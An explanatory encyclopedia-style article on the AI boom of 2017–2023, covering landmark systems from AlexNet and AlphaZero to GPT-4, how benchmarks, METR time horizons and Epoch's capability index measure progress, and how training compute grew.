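# The AI boom of the late 2010s and early 2020s and the calls to slow AI development

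## The main events from 2017 to 2023

The AI boom is a period of rapid growth in the abilities of artificial intelligence (AI), the number of people who use it and the money companies spend on it. Between about 2017 and 2023, the field went from programs that each did one job, such as playing Go or labelling photographs, to general assistants that could write essays and computer code and pass professional exams. The pace alarmed some of the people working on AI, and in March 2023 a public letter called for AI laboratories to stop training their most powerful systems for six months. The boom and the debate about whether to slow it were both continuing in December 2026.

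### Neural networks, training and tokens

Nearly every system in this history is a neural network, a program that turns an input (such as a photograph or a sentence) into an output by passing numbers through layers of simple units. Every connection between two units has a weight, a number that sets how strongly the first unit affects the second. The weights, together with a few other adjustable numbers, are the network's parameters. They start at random values, and a procedure called training, rather than a programmer, sets them. Training runs an example through the network, compares the output with the right answer, calculates how the error depends on each weight, and shifts every weight a little to reduce the error. After enough examples, often millions or billions, the network also gives good answers on new inputs. People in the field call the finished network a model.

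A large language model is a neural network with a very large number of parameters, trained to predict text. It processes text as tokens, which are common words or fragments of words. Given a passage, the model calculates a probability for each possible next token. Software picks a likely token, adds it to the passage and runs the model again, repeating this until it has produced a sentence, an essay or a program.

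All this takes an enormous amount of arithmetic. Researchers count it in floating-point operations, or FLOP, each of which is a single addition or multiplication of decimal numbers. A model's training compute is the total number of FLOP used to train it. Researchers compare finished models using benchmarks, which are fixed sets of test questions or tasks. A result on one of these benchmarks brought neural networks back into favour.

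### Image recognition and Go

ImageNet is a collection of photographs that online workers labelled by hand. From 2010 an annual contest used part of it as a benchmark. Teams had about 1.2 million training pictures in 1,000 categories, and the organisers scored each program on 150,000 other pictures. A program could offer five labels for each picture, and it made an error only if none of them was right. In 2012 a team at the University of Toronto entered a neural network that people now call AlexNet. Its error rate was 15.3%, compared with 26.2% for the runner-up.

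Little of the method was new, as the team explained in *ImageNet Classification with Deep Convolutional Neural Networks*. Researchers had worked out in the 1980s how to train networks with several layers, but networks with many layers gave disappointing results, and many researchers concluded that they were too difficult to train. The team later judged that the networks had "needed far more labeled data and hugely more computation". By 2012 the web supplied the pictures, and the computation came from graphics processing units (GPUs), video-game chips that do many calculations at once. The team's basic network, with 60 million parameters, took five to six days to train on two GPUs. The team also expected better results simply from waiting for faster GPUs and bigger data sets. That was a pretty good forecast of the next ten years, though it left out how much money companies would spend to get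 those results sooner.

The next landmark was in the board game Go. According to *Learning to Play* (2026), a book on game-playing programs, no scientist had found successful rules of thumb for Go, so a program had to learn from game records or from playing. DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory in London, built AlphaGo, which started from game records. In Seoul in March 2016, AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol, the top player of the previous decade, four games to one. DeepMind's chief executive, Demis Hassabis, wrote in *AlphaGo’s ultimate challenge* (2016) that the milestone had come "a decade earlier than many predicted".

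AlphaZero, which followed in December 2017, used no human games at all. Silver, Hubert and colleagues (2017), in *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm*, gave the program only the rules of chess, Go and shogi (Japanese chess) and had it play against itself, beginning with random moves. Its network takes a board position and puts out a probability for each move, plus an estimate of how the game will end. A search procedure uses both to look ahead and choose a move. When a game is over, training pulls the estimate towards the actual result and the probabilities towards the moves that the search favoured, so the next games are a little better and make better training material. AlphaZero overtook Stockfish, a champion chess program that relied on hand-made evaluation rules, after four hours of training, and once fully trained it lost none of 100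 games against it. (The four hours are slightly flattering, since DeepMind had 5,000 specialised chips generating games the whole time.)

According to *Learning to Play*, AlphaZero was the first program to show that one design could be both general and strong. However, Silver and colleagues trained a separate network for each game, so the network that played chess could not play Go. Board games also have exact rules and an undisputed winner, and a computer can play millions of rounds without human help. Writing a good letter has none of these advantages, and the general assistants of the 2020s came from a different line of research.

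### From the transformer to GPT-3

In June 2017, *Attention Is All You Need* (Vaswani, Shazeer and colleagues, 2017), a paper mostly by Google researchers, introduced the transformer, a network design for handling text. The researchers built it for translation. Earlier leading designs processed a sentence one position at a time, whereas a transformer can process all the positions in a training sentence at once, which suits GPUs. The larger of the paper's two models trained in 3.5 days on eight GPUs, using about 2.3 × 10¹⁹ floating-point operations (FLOP). It translated English into German better than any earlier system on the same benchmark, including one that had used about eight times as much training compute.

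On 14 February 2019, OpenAI, an AI company in San Francisco, announced GPT-2, a transformer with 1.5 billion parameters trained only to predict the next word in the text of 8 million web pages. OpenAI's *Better language models and their implications* (2019) reported that the model could answer questions, summarise and translate to some extent, with no training aimed at any of these tasks. The company attributed this to the demonstrations of many tasks in ordinary web text. For instance, a page may print a question above its answer, or a French sentence beside its English translation, and predicting such text well requires some skill at answering questions or translating.

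GPT-2 produced reasonable text only about half the time, even on topics common in its training data, and it sometimes described fires burning under water. OpenAI nevertheless feared that people would use it for spam, impersonation and misleading news, so it withheld the full model at first and released smaller versions in stages. OpenAI acknowledged that other researchers could reproduce the work, so it hoped at most to gain time for discussion.

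GPT-3, introduced in May 2020, was more than 100 times larger than GPT-2. *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (Brown, Mann and colleagues, 2020) reports that it had 175 billion parameters, ten times as many as any previous language model of the same general type. It was also trained on more text. *Multimodal Deep Learning* (2023) puts the data set at around 500 billion tokens, and the textbook *Dive into Deep Learning* (2021) gives the amount used in training as 300 billion. A young American child hears about 6 million words a year, so hearing even the smaller amount would take tens of thousands of years.

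The more important change was in how people could use the model. Until then, developers typically had to collect thousands of labelled examples of a new task and train the model further on them to get strong performance. With GPT-3, a user could type a few examples at the start of the text, usually between 10 and 100 in Brown and colleagues' tests, and the model continued the pattern without any change to its parameters. Given a list of English words with their French translations, followed by one more English word, it would produce the French for that word. The same approach worked for three-digit arithmetic and for unscrambling words, and GPT-3 could write news articles that people had difficulty telling from human ones. It still struggled with some tests of reading comprehension and of whether one sentence follows from another. *The AI Index 2021 Annual Report* (2021), a yearly survey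 of the field, notes that the ability to work from a few examples was mostly absent in GPT-2. The two models had nearly the same design, so most of the difference came from scale, which gave developers a reason to build bigger models.

### AlphaFold 2 and the image generators

The other big advance of 2020 was AlphaFold 2, DeepMind's system for predicting the shapes of proteins. Proteins are chains of small molecules that fold into three-dimensional shapes, and working out one shape in a laboratory can take months or years. Predicting the shape from the chain alone had been an open problem for more than 50 years. DeepMind entered AlphaFold 2 in the 2020 round of CASP, a contest held every two years that tests prediction methods on structures that laboratories have recently solved but not yet made public. *Highly accurate protein structure prediction with AlphaFold* (Jumper, Evans and colleagues,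 2021) reported a median error for the protein's backbone of 0.96 ångström, less than the width of a carbon atom (about 1.4 ångström), compared with 2.8 ångström for the next best method.

Unlike the period's more general systems, AlphaFold 2 predicts only protein structures, and its developers built knowledge of physics, geometry and evolution into the network. It shared some techniques with language models, including the transformer's attention method, and it showed that a narrow system could still produce one of the period's largest scientific gains.

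In January 2021, OpenAI introduced DALL-E, which makes images from written descriptions. DALL-E 2, Midjourney and Stable Diffusion followed in 2022, and people who could not draw or program could now make an illustration by typing a sentence.

### ChatGPT and GPT-4

OpenAI released ChatGPT on 30 November 2022, according to HISTORY.com's *ChatGPT, the generative AI chatbot, is released* (2025). OpenAI (2022) said at the launch that ChatGPT came from a GPT-3.5 series model that had finished training early that year. The company had since trained the model further on conversations and people's rankings of its answers, and it offered the result in a free chat window. OpenAI called the release a research preview to collect feedback and warned that the system sometimes wrote plausible but wrong answers.

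OpenAI released GPT-4 on 14 March 2023. In its announcement, the company conceded that the model was "less capable than humans in many real-world scenarios" (quoted in Willison, 2023). GPT-4 accepted images as well as text, and it passed a simulated bar exam, the test for qualifying as a lawyer in the United States. OpenAI placed its score in the top 10% of test takers, but *A Llama walks into the 'Bar'* (2025) describes a re-analysis that put it well below that.

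OpenAI disclosed less about GPT-4 than researchers had disclosed about some earlier models. Vaswani and colleagues had published the number of GPUs, the training time and the FLOP used to train their translation system, and Brown and colleagues had given GPT-3's size. OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) gives neither the number of parameters nor the training compute, citing competition and safety. Outsiders measuring the growth in computing power therefore have to rely on estimates for GPT-4.

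### When the boom began, and the booms before it

Writers date the start of the boom to 2012, 2017 or 2022, mostly because they are tracking different things. Those who choose 2012 focus on method, since neural networks with many layers ("deep learning") took over one area of AI after another following AlexNet. Those who choose 2017 are thinking of language models, because GPT-2, GPT-3 and GPT-4 all use the transformer, a design introduced that year. The 2022 date is based on public use of ChatGPT, which was released that November and had an estimated 100 million users by the following January.

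Of these dates, 2022 is the weakest for technical progress, because GPT-3 had shown the key ability two years earlier and the model behind ChatGPT had been finished for months. It is probably the best date for the politics of AI. For general assistants, 2017 makes the most sense, but only in hindsight. The transformer's inventors were presenting a better translation system, and little in their results that June would have led a reader to expect ChatGPT.

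AI had boomed twice before, and each boom ended in a collapse in funding that researchers call an AI winter. Many of the researchers who founded the field at a workshop at Dartmouth College in 1956 predicted that machines would be as intelligent as people within a generation. In 1974, after criticism from the mathematician James Lighthill and pressure from the US Congress, the British and American governments stopped funding undirected AI research. Investment returned in the 1980s, largely for expert systems, which apply rules that programmers have taken from human specialists. The industry was worth more than a billion dollars by the end of the 1980s, but investors then lost interest. In both cases people had promised more than the machines of the time could deliver. If the Toronto team was right about the neural networks of the 1980s, the machines fell short partly because they lacked data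 and computing power.

A third AI winter had not come by December 2026. AI systems now work on their own for long stretches and often finish programming tasks that would take a skilled person a day or more. They are also making new discoveries in mathematics at an increasing rate.

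## How much AI systems improved on tests

GPT-2 described fires burning under water in February 2019, and GPT-4 passed a simulated bar exam in March 2023. Researchers relied on benchmarks to measure the size of that change, which two anecdotes cannot show. Scores rose enormously, but within a few years most of the tests had become too easy to measure further progress, and high scores often overstated what the models could do.

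### How researchers build and score a benchmark

Benchmark builders pick an ability, such as understanding short passages of English, and collect questions with known answers. They often publish some questions for developers to train on and keep the answers to the rest secret. They also set a scoring rule. The score on a multiple-choice test is usually the percentage of right answers. For a programming test, a computer runs the model's code and checks the results.

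Interpreting a score requires knowing what guessing would produce. A program that picks at random among four options gets 25% on average, so 30% on such a test is close to no knowledge at all. If a model knows a share k of the answers and guesses the rest, its expected score is k + (1 − k)/4. Solving for k gives a rough estimate of how much the model knows. A score of 62.5%, for example, corresponds to knowing half the answers.

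Test developers usually also give the test to people, whose score serves as the human baseline. This baseline depends a lot on who takes the test, so "above human level" has at different times meant scoring above briefly trained online workers or above specialists.

### GLUE and SuperGLUE

In April 2018, researchers from New York University, the University of Washington and DeepMind released GLUE, a benchmark of nine tasks in understanding English, such as deciding whether a film review is favourable or whether one sentence follows from another. A system's GLUE score is its average over the tasks. The researchers' own best system scored about 70. BERT, a transformer from Google, reached 80.5 that October. By early July 2019, about 15 months after GLUE's release, the top system scored 88.4, above the human baseline of 87.1.

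That baseline came from online workers who had read short instructions and practised on about 20 examples. Programs could also take shortcuts that the test's builders had not intended. In a 2018 experiment on the data behind one of GLUE's tasks, Suchin Gururangan and colleagues hid the first sentence of each pair, which should have made it impossible to judge whether the second followed from it. A simple program still picked the right one of three possible answers about 53% of the time, because the people who wrote the questions had tended to use words like "never" in contradictions. So a score of 88.4 did not show that a program understood English as well as a person.

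GLUE's successor, SuperGLUE, came out in May 2019 with eight tasks on which people still did much better than programs. A system based on BERT initially scored about 20 points below the human baseline of 89.8. Systems from Microsoft and Google passed that baseline in January 2021, with scores of 90.3 and 90.2. By then both benchmarks were saturated, meaning that the top systems scored too high for the tests to be useful in comparing them.

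The top systems in these rankings had received extra training for each task. Without it, GPT-3 scored 71.8 on SuperGLUE when given 32 examples per task. That was far behind the leaders but slightly ahead of a BERT model with the extra training.

### MMLU and HumanEval

In September 2020, Dan Hendrycks and colleagues published MMLU, a broader test for general models like GPT-3. It has about 14,000 four-option questions in 57 subjects, from elementary mathematics to law and medicine, and many of them came from practice exams on the web. The largest GPT-3 model scored 43.9%, while its smaller versions stayed near the 25% expected from guessing. This was one of several cases in which an ability appeared rather suddenly as models grew. GPT-3.5 scored 70.0% and GPT-4 86.4%. Corrected for guessing, these scores suggest that GPT-3 could answer about 25% of the questions and GPT-4 about 82%. That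 share more than tripled in under three years, while the raw score roughly doubled.

Online workers without special knowledge scored 34.5% on MMLU. Hendrycks and colleagues estimated expert performance at about 90% from top candidates' scores on real exams, and made educated guesses where no such scores existed, rather than giving experts the test. Leading models passed 90% in 2024. By then the test could measure little further improvement, because a later check found mistakes in roughly 6.5% of the questions, and getting the last few points depends partly on matching errors in the answer key.

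HumanEval, which OpenAI released in July 2021, tests programming with 164 hand-written problems. The model receives the name of a short function and a description of what it should do, and it writes the code. An answer counts only if the code passes all of the problem's test cases, of which there are about eight on average, so guessing earns practically nothing. GPT-3 solved 0% of the problems, and Codex, a GPT model that OpenAI had trained further on public code, solved 28.8%. GPT-3.5 later solved 48.1% and GPT-4 67.0%.

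Those figures allow one attempt per problem. Researchers also report pass@k, the probability that at least one of k attempts succeeds. They generate n attempts, count the number c that pass, and calculate

pass@k = 1 − (n − c choose k) / (n choose k),

where the fraction is the chance that k attempts drawn from the n all fail. If 3 attempts out of 10 pass, pass@1 is 30% and pass@3 is about 71%. Codex rose from 28.8% to about 70% when it had 100 attempts at each problem. This matters when comparing headlines, since a company can raise its score a good deal just by counting more attempts.

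### GPT-4's exam results

OpenAI's technical report on GPT-4 also gave results on exams designed for people. The company used recent public exam papers and commercial practice exams, and had not trained the model specifically for any of them. The table shows some of the results, with OpenAI's estimates of the model's percentile among human candidates.

| Exam | GPT-3.5 | GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|
| Uniform Bar Exam | 213 of 400 (10th) | 298 of 400 (90th) |
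| LSAT, for law school admission | 149 (40th) | 163 (88th) |
| SAT Math, for college admission | 590 of 800 (70th) | 700 of 800 (89th) |
| GRE Writing, for graduate school | 4 of 6 (54th) | 4 of 6 (54th) |
| Advanced Placement English Literature | 2 of 5 (8th–22nd) | 2 of 5 (8th–22nd) |
| US Biology Olympiad semifinal | 43 of 150 (31st–33rd) | 87 of 150 (99th–100th) |
| Codeforces programming contests | 260 (below 5th) | 392 (below 5th) |

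The gains were very uneven. GPT-4 did about as well as the best school biology students in the country but showed no improvement on two exams that involve writing essays.

GPT-4's bar exam result got the most attention. Eric Martínez, a researcher at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, re-analyzed it and lowered the percentile, tracing OpenAI's figure to a comparison with people who took the exam in February. February candidates score lower than a typical group because many of them failed the previous July. Compared with July candidates, Martínez estimated that GPT-4 scored below the 69th percentile overall and at about the 48th on the essays. The estimates fell to the 62nd and 42nd compared with first-time candidates, and to the 48th and 15th compared with people who went on to pass. Martínez also noted that the essays had not gone through the official grading process.

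None of this affects the multiple-choice results. GPT-4's score of 298 passes in every state that uses this exam, and GPT-3.5's 213 clearly fails, so the improvement was real. It was a mistake, though, to describe GPT-4's result as better than that of nine in ten lawyers.

### Questions that leak into the training data

Developers train language models on a large part of the public web, which includes many benchmark questions and their answers. This overlap, which researchers call contamination, can let a model score well by repeating answers it could not have worked out. OpenAI wrote the programming problems in HumanEval by hand because solutions to existing ones were widely available online.

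Keeping test questions out of training data is difficult. Brown and colleagues tried to remove overlaps with their benchmarks before training GPT-3, but a bug in the filter left some in, and training again would have cost too much. For GPT-4, OpenAI searched the training data for fragments of each exam question, scored the exam again without the questions it found, and reported the lower of the two scores. This method finds copied text but can miss reworded or translated questions.

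In March 2023 the engineer Horace He tried GPT-4 on some of the easiest problems from Codeforces, the programming contest in the table. It solved all ten problems from before 2021 and none of the ten recent ones. Twenty problems is a small sample, but a difference this large would occur by chance less than once in 100,000 tries. The most likely explanation is that GPT-4's training data, which mostly ended in September 2021, included solutions to the old problems.

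But contamination does not explain most of the progress. OpenAI found that about a quarter of HumanEval had leaked into GPT-4's training data, but the model solved about 66% of the remaining problems, compared with 67% overall. In 2024 the company Scale AI wrote a new set of school mathematics questions to match a popular benchmark. Some models did noticeably worse on the new questions, but the leading ones scored about the same on both sets.

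A bigger problem is that exams are unlike jobs. A model could do very well on the bar exam and still be unable to run a case. The multiple-choice half of the exam has 200 separate questions in six hours, less than two minutes for each, and the rest is half-hour essays and two 90-minute exercises. A lawyer may work on one case for months, has to find out which facts matter, and often learns only years later whether the advice was good.

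### METR's time horizon

METR, a nonprofit in California that evaluates AI systems, built a measure of how long a task AI models can complete. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (Kwa, West and colleagues, 2025) defines a model's time horizon as the time skilled people take to do tasks that the model completes with a 50% success rate. The 170 tasks were mostly in software, machine learning and cybersecurity. The shortest, such as picking out which of four files is a certain type of program, take a person a few seconds. One task of about an hour is to write a program that converts data from one format to another, and an eight-hour task is to make a tool for testing trading strategies run 30 times faster.

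METR paid professionals with about five years' experience on average to do the tasks, and recorded more than 800 attempts totalling 2,529 hours. The length of a task is the geometric mean of the successful times, so times of one hour and four hours give two hours. For 21 tasks the researchers had to estimate the length themselves. They then ran each model about eight times on every task and fitted a curve to its successes and failures:

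P(success) = σ(β(log h − log t)), where σ(x) = 1/(1 + e⁻ˣ).

Here t is the time the task takes a human, and h and β are fitted separately for each model. The function σ turns a number into a probability between 0 and 1. When t equals h, the bracket is zero and the probability is 50%, so h is the time horizon. The parameter β sets how quickly success falls off as tasks get longer. The same curve also gives an 80% horizon, the task length at which the model succeeds 80% of the time. For most models, this is four to six times shorter than the 50% horizon.

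| Model (year of release) | 50% horizon | 80% horizon |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 (2019) | 2 seconds | under 1 second |
| GPT-3 (2020) | 9 seconds | 2 seconds |
| GPT-3.5 (2022) | 36 seconds | 10 seconds |
| GPT-4 (2023) | 5 minutes | 1 minute |

(OpenAI had withdrawn the original GPT-3 and GPT-3.5 by the time of the study, so METR tested replacements that the company described as equivalent.)

A model that could pass the bar exam therefore failed half the time on five-minute software tasks. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* helps reconcile these results by counting a thousand separate one-hour problems as a one-hour task done a thousand times. By that standard, much of the bar exam is a series of two-minute tasks.

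Kwa and colleagues found that the time horizon of the leading models had doubled about every seven months since 2019. GPT-4 came out 49 months after GPT-2, long enough for seven doublings, or a 128-fold increase. Multiplying GPT-2's two seconds by 128 gives a little over four minutes, which is close to what METR measured for GPT-4. By April 2025 OpenAI's o3 model had reached 110 minutes, somewhat above the trend.

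The trend seems more reliable than the individual values. When METR (2026) moved to a larger set of tasks in January, its estimate for a November 2023 version of GPT-4 fell from nine minutes to four, but the long-run doubling time stayed at about seven months. (METR did not retest the models from before 2023, so that comparison reuses their old values.) In November, ErnestScribbler (2026) redid the calculation in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, a post on the forum LessWrong, allowing for uncertainty in the human times. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version, but the horizons could be off by a factor of 2.3 in either direction if METR's testers were consistently fast or slow.

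Even when the doubling time is constant, some doublings can be harder than others. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) recalculated the horizons of 26 models and found that tasks of 2 to 30 minutes are all about equally difficult for AI. A modest gain in ability can therefore raise a model's horizon from 3 minutes to 30, while raising it from 30 minutes to 5 hours takes a much larger gain. GPT-4's horizon is in the 2-to-30-minute range, which may be why estimates of it varied so much.

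The tasks are also tidier than most work, since they come with clear instructions and a computer can score them. Kwa and colleagues rated the longer tasks for "messiness", for example whether the situation changes during the work. Models did worse on the messier tasks but improved at a similar rate to the less messy ones. METR's timings also come from people new to the code. In a small test on METR's own software, outside contractors took 5 to 18 times as long as the staff who maintained it, so a two-hour task for METR's testers might take an insider a few minutes.

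### The Epoch Capabilities Index

Measuring the time horizon requires a special set of tasks and a lot of paid human labour. Epoch AI, a research organisation that collects data on AI, instead combined existing results. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025) addresses the problem that an old model and a new one have often taken no tests in common, because the old tests are now too easy and the new ones would have been too hard for the old model. Models in between have taken some of each, so their scores can link the two ends. The paper used 1,324 scores from 179 models on 38 benchmarks, leaving out any model with results on three benchmarks or fewer.

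Their formula resembles METR's, but without human times:

score = σ(α(C − D)).

C is the model's capability, D is the benchmark's difficulty, and α is how steeply scores on that benchmark rise with capability. A computer adjusts C, D and α together until the predicted scores are as close as possible to the real ones. Only the gap between C and D matters, so the researchers fixed the scale by giving one benchmark, WinoGrande, a D of 0 and an α of 1.

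On this scale, GPT-4 is at 1.60 and GPT-5, released in August 2025, is at 2.65. On a benchmark with a difficulty of 1.60 and a slope of 1, the formula predicts a score of 50% for GPT-4 and σ(1.05), or about 74%, for GPT-5. With a slope of 3, GPT-5 would score about 96%, nearly saturating the benchmark. The capability of the best models rose in a roughly straight line, by about 0.55 a year. The formula includes neither dates nor training compute, so the researchers had not built this trend into it.

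Capability on this scale (C) also tracks METR's results well. The fitted relationship is time horizon in minutes = exp(3.69 × C − 4.58). It gives just under 4 minutes for GPT-4 and about 3 hours for GPT-5, for which METR measured 2 hours 17 minutes. This is more a check on consistency than an independent test, since the researchers used METR's figures to fit the relationship.

A single number cannot show that a model is good at some things and bad at others. Anthropic's Claude models did better than the formula predicted on a programming benchmark and worse on one that involves images. The formula also assumes that scores run from 0% to 100%, which is wrong for a multiple-choice test where guessing earns 25%. These errors seem tolerable when tracking the most capable models over several years, but they could easily change the order of two models released in the same month.

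### The two measures in late 2026

The public version of Epoch's index uses larger numbers. Epoch launched it with Claude 3.5 Sonnet, from June 2024, set at 130 and GPT-5 at 150. According to Epoch AI's *Trends in AI*, updated in November 2026, the frontier has advanced by 14 points a year since September 2024, compared with 6 points a year for non-reasoning models. In September 2024, OpenAI introduced the first reasoning models, which work through a problem step by step before answering. The comparison probably overstates the effect of the new method alone, because companies also moved their money and effort to reasoning models.

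METR's measure also rose faster, but by early 2026 its test had few tasks that were hard enough for the best models. Cotra (2026), in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, reported a time horizon of about 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6, with a 95% confidence interval from 5.3 to 66 hours. Cotra, who works at METR, explained that the test was nearly saturated and had few very long tasks. In May METR added a warning that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable.

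METR then assembled harder tasks. In November, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) reported in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that time horizons were doubling about every 3.6 months and that public models reached up to 27 hours on new tasks with checkable answers. Time horizons grow a little more than threefold in a year if they double every seven months, and tenfold if they double every 3.6 months. Four years at the faster rate would multiply them by about 10,000, turning 27 hours into more than a century of full-time work. Nobody has shown that the measure is meaningful at such lengths. Even for the new tasks, most of the human completion times are estimates, as Faisal (2026) points out in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work*.

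Progress has been easiest to show where a computer can check the answer. Epoch AI found an acceleration on three measures that lean heavily on programming and mathematics, but cautioned that progress on other kinds of work may not have sped up as much. METR's update included a few tasks that call for judgment. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), models had to design new AI evaluations, and METR's staff found none of them useful. Models are improving at this too, however, as the best recent attempts were rated "borderline above the bar", up from "clearly below the bar" a year earlier.

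AI systems also did worse in real workplaces than their headline time horizons would suggest. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) tried six models on tasks from Epoch's own work. None of them, including the two at the top of Epoch's index, met the standard Epoch expects of an employee. AI agents at OpenAI completed 46% of two-to-four-hour research tasks without human help, but failed 75% of complex programming tasks in the software that runs finished models, according to *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (Udinmwen, 2026).

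Naam (2026), an author and investor, used such data to challenge METR's chart in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*. Naam calculated 80% horizons for real work of about 16 minutes at OpenAI and 9 minutes at Google. Estimates for the same models based on METR's chart and Epoch's index were 33 and 41 times longer. Part of the gap may arise because the estimates count different people's time. If the companies' figures reflect employees who know the code, METR's finding that contractors take 5 to 18 times as long would account for much of the difference. The messiness of real work could plausibly explain the remaining factor of two to eight.

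## The growth in computing power and the money that paid for it

During the boom, the computing power used to train AI models grew far faster than any test score. OpenAI used roughly 67 times as much computing power to train GPT-4 as GPT-3, and about 45 million times as much as the Toronto team used for AlexNet in 2012. Developers kept adding computing power because it had reliably made models better at predicting text. AlexNet needed two video-game chips, but the hardware for GPT-4 cost hundreds of millions of dollars, and growth on that scale depended on investors.

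### Estimating a model's training compute

For a large language model, researchers usually estimate training compute with the formula

C ≈ 6ND,

where C is the training compute in FLOP, N is the number of parameters and D is the number of training tokens.

*Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues, 2020) explains that the six comes from the two stages of a training step. In the first stage, the network processes a token and makes a prediction, using each parameter in one multiplication and one addition. In the second, training works backwards through the layers to calculate how to reduce the error. Brown and colleagues note that this takes two calculations, each needing about as many operations as the first stage. One calculates how the error depends on each parameter, and the other how it depends on each unit's output, which is needed to correct the layer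 before. The total is 2 + 4 = 6 operations per parameter per token.

GPT-3 had 175 billion parameters, and OpenAI trained it on 300 billion tokens, so

C ≈ 6 × (1.75 × 10¹¹) × (3 × 10¹¹) = 3.15 × 10²³ FLOP.

(Brown and colleagues count 3.14 × 10²³ calculations, using the more exact figure of 174.6 billion parameters.) A person doing one calculation every second would need about 10 million billion years to do them all.

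The formula leaves out some of the work, such as the attention step in which a transformer compares tokens with each other, but that was typically under 10% of the total for GPT-3 and similar models. The error can be larger for newer models that send each token through only part of the network, so for these N has to be the number of parameters used for each token. *UberWeb* (2026), a paper on multilingual training data, lists a model called Trinity Large with 400 billion parameters, of which 13 billion are used for each token. Training it on 17 trillion tokens took about 1.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP, and using all 400 billion parameters in the formula would give an answer 31 times too high.

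OpenAI never published N or D for GPT-4, so outsiders have to use a second method, multiplying the number of chips by the training time, the chips' top speed and the share of that speed the chips actually reach. That share is usually 30% to 50% in large training runs, according to Epoch AI, because chips often wait for data. OpenAI tried both methods on AlexNet in 2018. Two GPUs with a top speed of 1.58 × 10¹² FLOP per second each, running for five and a half days at an assumed 33% of that speed, come to 5.0 × 10¹⁷ FLOP. Counting the operations in the network gives 4.7 × 10¹⁷.

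Estimates of training compute can vary widely depending on what share of the chips' full speed they assume. Vaswani and colleagues put the training compute of their larger transformer at 2.3 × 10¹⁹ FLOP, while OpenAI's estimate was about a third of that. A gap of that size would result if one estimate assumed full speed and the other assumed a third of it.

Epoch AI used the second method to estimate GPT-4's training compute at 2.1 × 10²⁵ FLOP, a figure it labels low-precision. When even the hardware is unknown, Epoch's researchers estimate compute from benchmark scores. When they tested this on models whose compute they knew, the results were off by a factor of 2.2 on average. Some recent figures are even less certain. For GPT-4.5, which OpenAI released in February 2025, one of Epoch's lists gives 6.4 × 10²⁵ FLOP and another gives 2.1 × 10²⁶. Errors of this size hardly matter when measuring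 growth by a factor of several million, but they can greatly change the apparent growth over a year or two.

### How fast training compute grew

In May 2018 OpenAI published *AI and Compute*, an analysis by Dario Amodei and Danny Hernandez, which found that the computing power used to train the largest well-known systems had doubled every 3.4 months since 2012. It had grown 300,000-fold between AlexNet and AlphaGo Zero, a version of DeepMind's Go program that learned without human games. In an addendum, the company reported that training compute had doubled only about every two years between 1959 and 2012, roughly matching Moore's law, the observation that the number of transistors on a chip doubles at about that rate. At the older pace, compute would have grown about sixfold in the five years from AlexNet to AlphaGo Zero.

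Two months later, Carey (2018), in *Interpreting AI compute trends*, objected that nobody could afford this for long, because chips were getting cheaper much more slowly than compute was growing. The cost of the largest experiment would therefore rise tenfold every 1.1 to 1.4 years. Carey estimated that AlphaGo Zero had cost about $10 million. If the trend continued, a single experiment would cost $20 billion, about the yearly research budget of Amazon or Google, within roughly 3.5 to 4.5 years, and $200 billion, or 1% of the American economy's annual output, in five or six. Even if new hardware made computing a thousand times cheaper than expected, the trend would have to end in about ten years. OpenAI had accepted that cost would eventually limit the growth, but it pointed out that the world spent a trillion dollars a year on hardware and cautioned against being sure that the growth would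 stop soon.

Carey was right that the trend could not last, but it ended well before anybody ran out of money. GPT-3, the largest model of 2020, used only 1.5 times as much compute as AlphaGo Zero, according to an analysis by Alex Lyzhov. If compute had kept doubling every 3.4 months, GPT-3 would have used more than 500 times as much.

*Compute Trends Across Three Eras of Machine Learning* (Sevilla, Heim and colleagues, 2022) covered 123 important systems, compared with 15 in OpenAI's original analysis. It found that compute doubled about every 21 months before 2010 and about every six months from 2010 to 2022. It also separated out a group of very large models, beginning with AlphaGo in late 2015, that used around 100 times as much compute as ordinary models of their time. Compute in this group doubled more slowly, about every ten months, but the group had only 16 models, so the slower growth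 could be noise. The researchers were not confident that the two groups were really distinct.

Most of the disagreement with OpenAI comes from the choice of years. When Sevilla and colleagues restricted their data to OpenAI's period, they got a doubling time of 3.7 months. DeepMind's Go programs, which used an exceptional amount of computing, came at the end of OpenAI's chart and made the line steeper. In a chart running to 2022, the Go programs are in the middle, and the growth after them looks slow.

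The figure for AlphaGo Zero is also uncertain. Epoch AI now lists it at 6.5 × 10²⁰ FLOP, about 250 times less than the 2018 estimate. The lower figure may count only the updates to the network and not the practice games, which took most of the computing. With the lower figure, the growth from AlexNet to AlphaGo Zero is about 1,400-fold instead of 300,000-fold, and the doubling time is nearly six months, close to what Sevilla and colleagues found.

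Sevilla went on to direct Epoch AI, which repeated the analysis in 2024 with three times as many compute estimates and concluded that training compute was growing by a factor of 4 to 5 a year. For frontier models, which it defined as the ten with the most training compute at any time, it found that growth had slowed to 4.2 times a year after about 2018. One possible reason, which Epoch was not sure of, is that researchers had at first scaled up on existing hardware, while training runs above about 10²² FLOP required large clusters of chips built for the purpose. The 4.2 figure leaves out two of the Go programs, and including them lowers it to 3.3.

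The computing power used to train language models grew faster for a while, by 9.5 times a year between June 2017 and May 2024, because these models started far behind the largest systems in other fields. They caught up around the middle of 2020, about when GPT-3 came out, and growth for the largest of them then slowed to about 5 times a year.

| Analysis | Systems and period | Doubling time | Growth per year |
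|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, 2018 | Largest well-known systems, 2012–2017 | 3.4 months | 11.5× |
| Sevilla and colleagues, 2022 | All important systems, 2010–2022 | 5.6 months | 4.4× |
| Sevilla and colleagues, 2022 | Very large systems, 2015–2022 | 9.9 months | 2.3× |
| Epoch AI, 2024 | Notable models, 2010–2024 | 5.9 months | 4.1× |
| Epoch AI, 2024 | Frontier models, 2018–2024 | 5.8 months | 4.2× |

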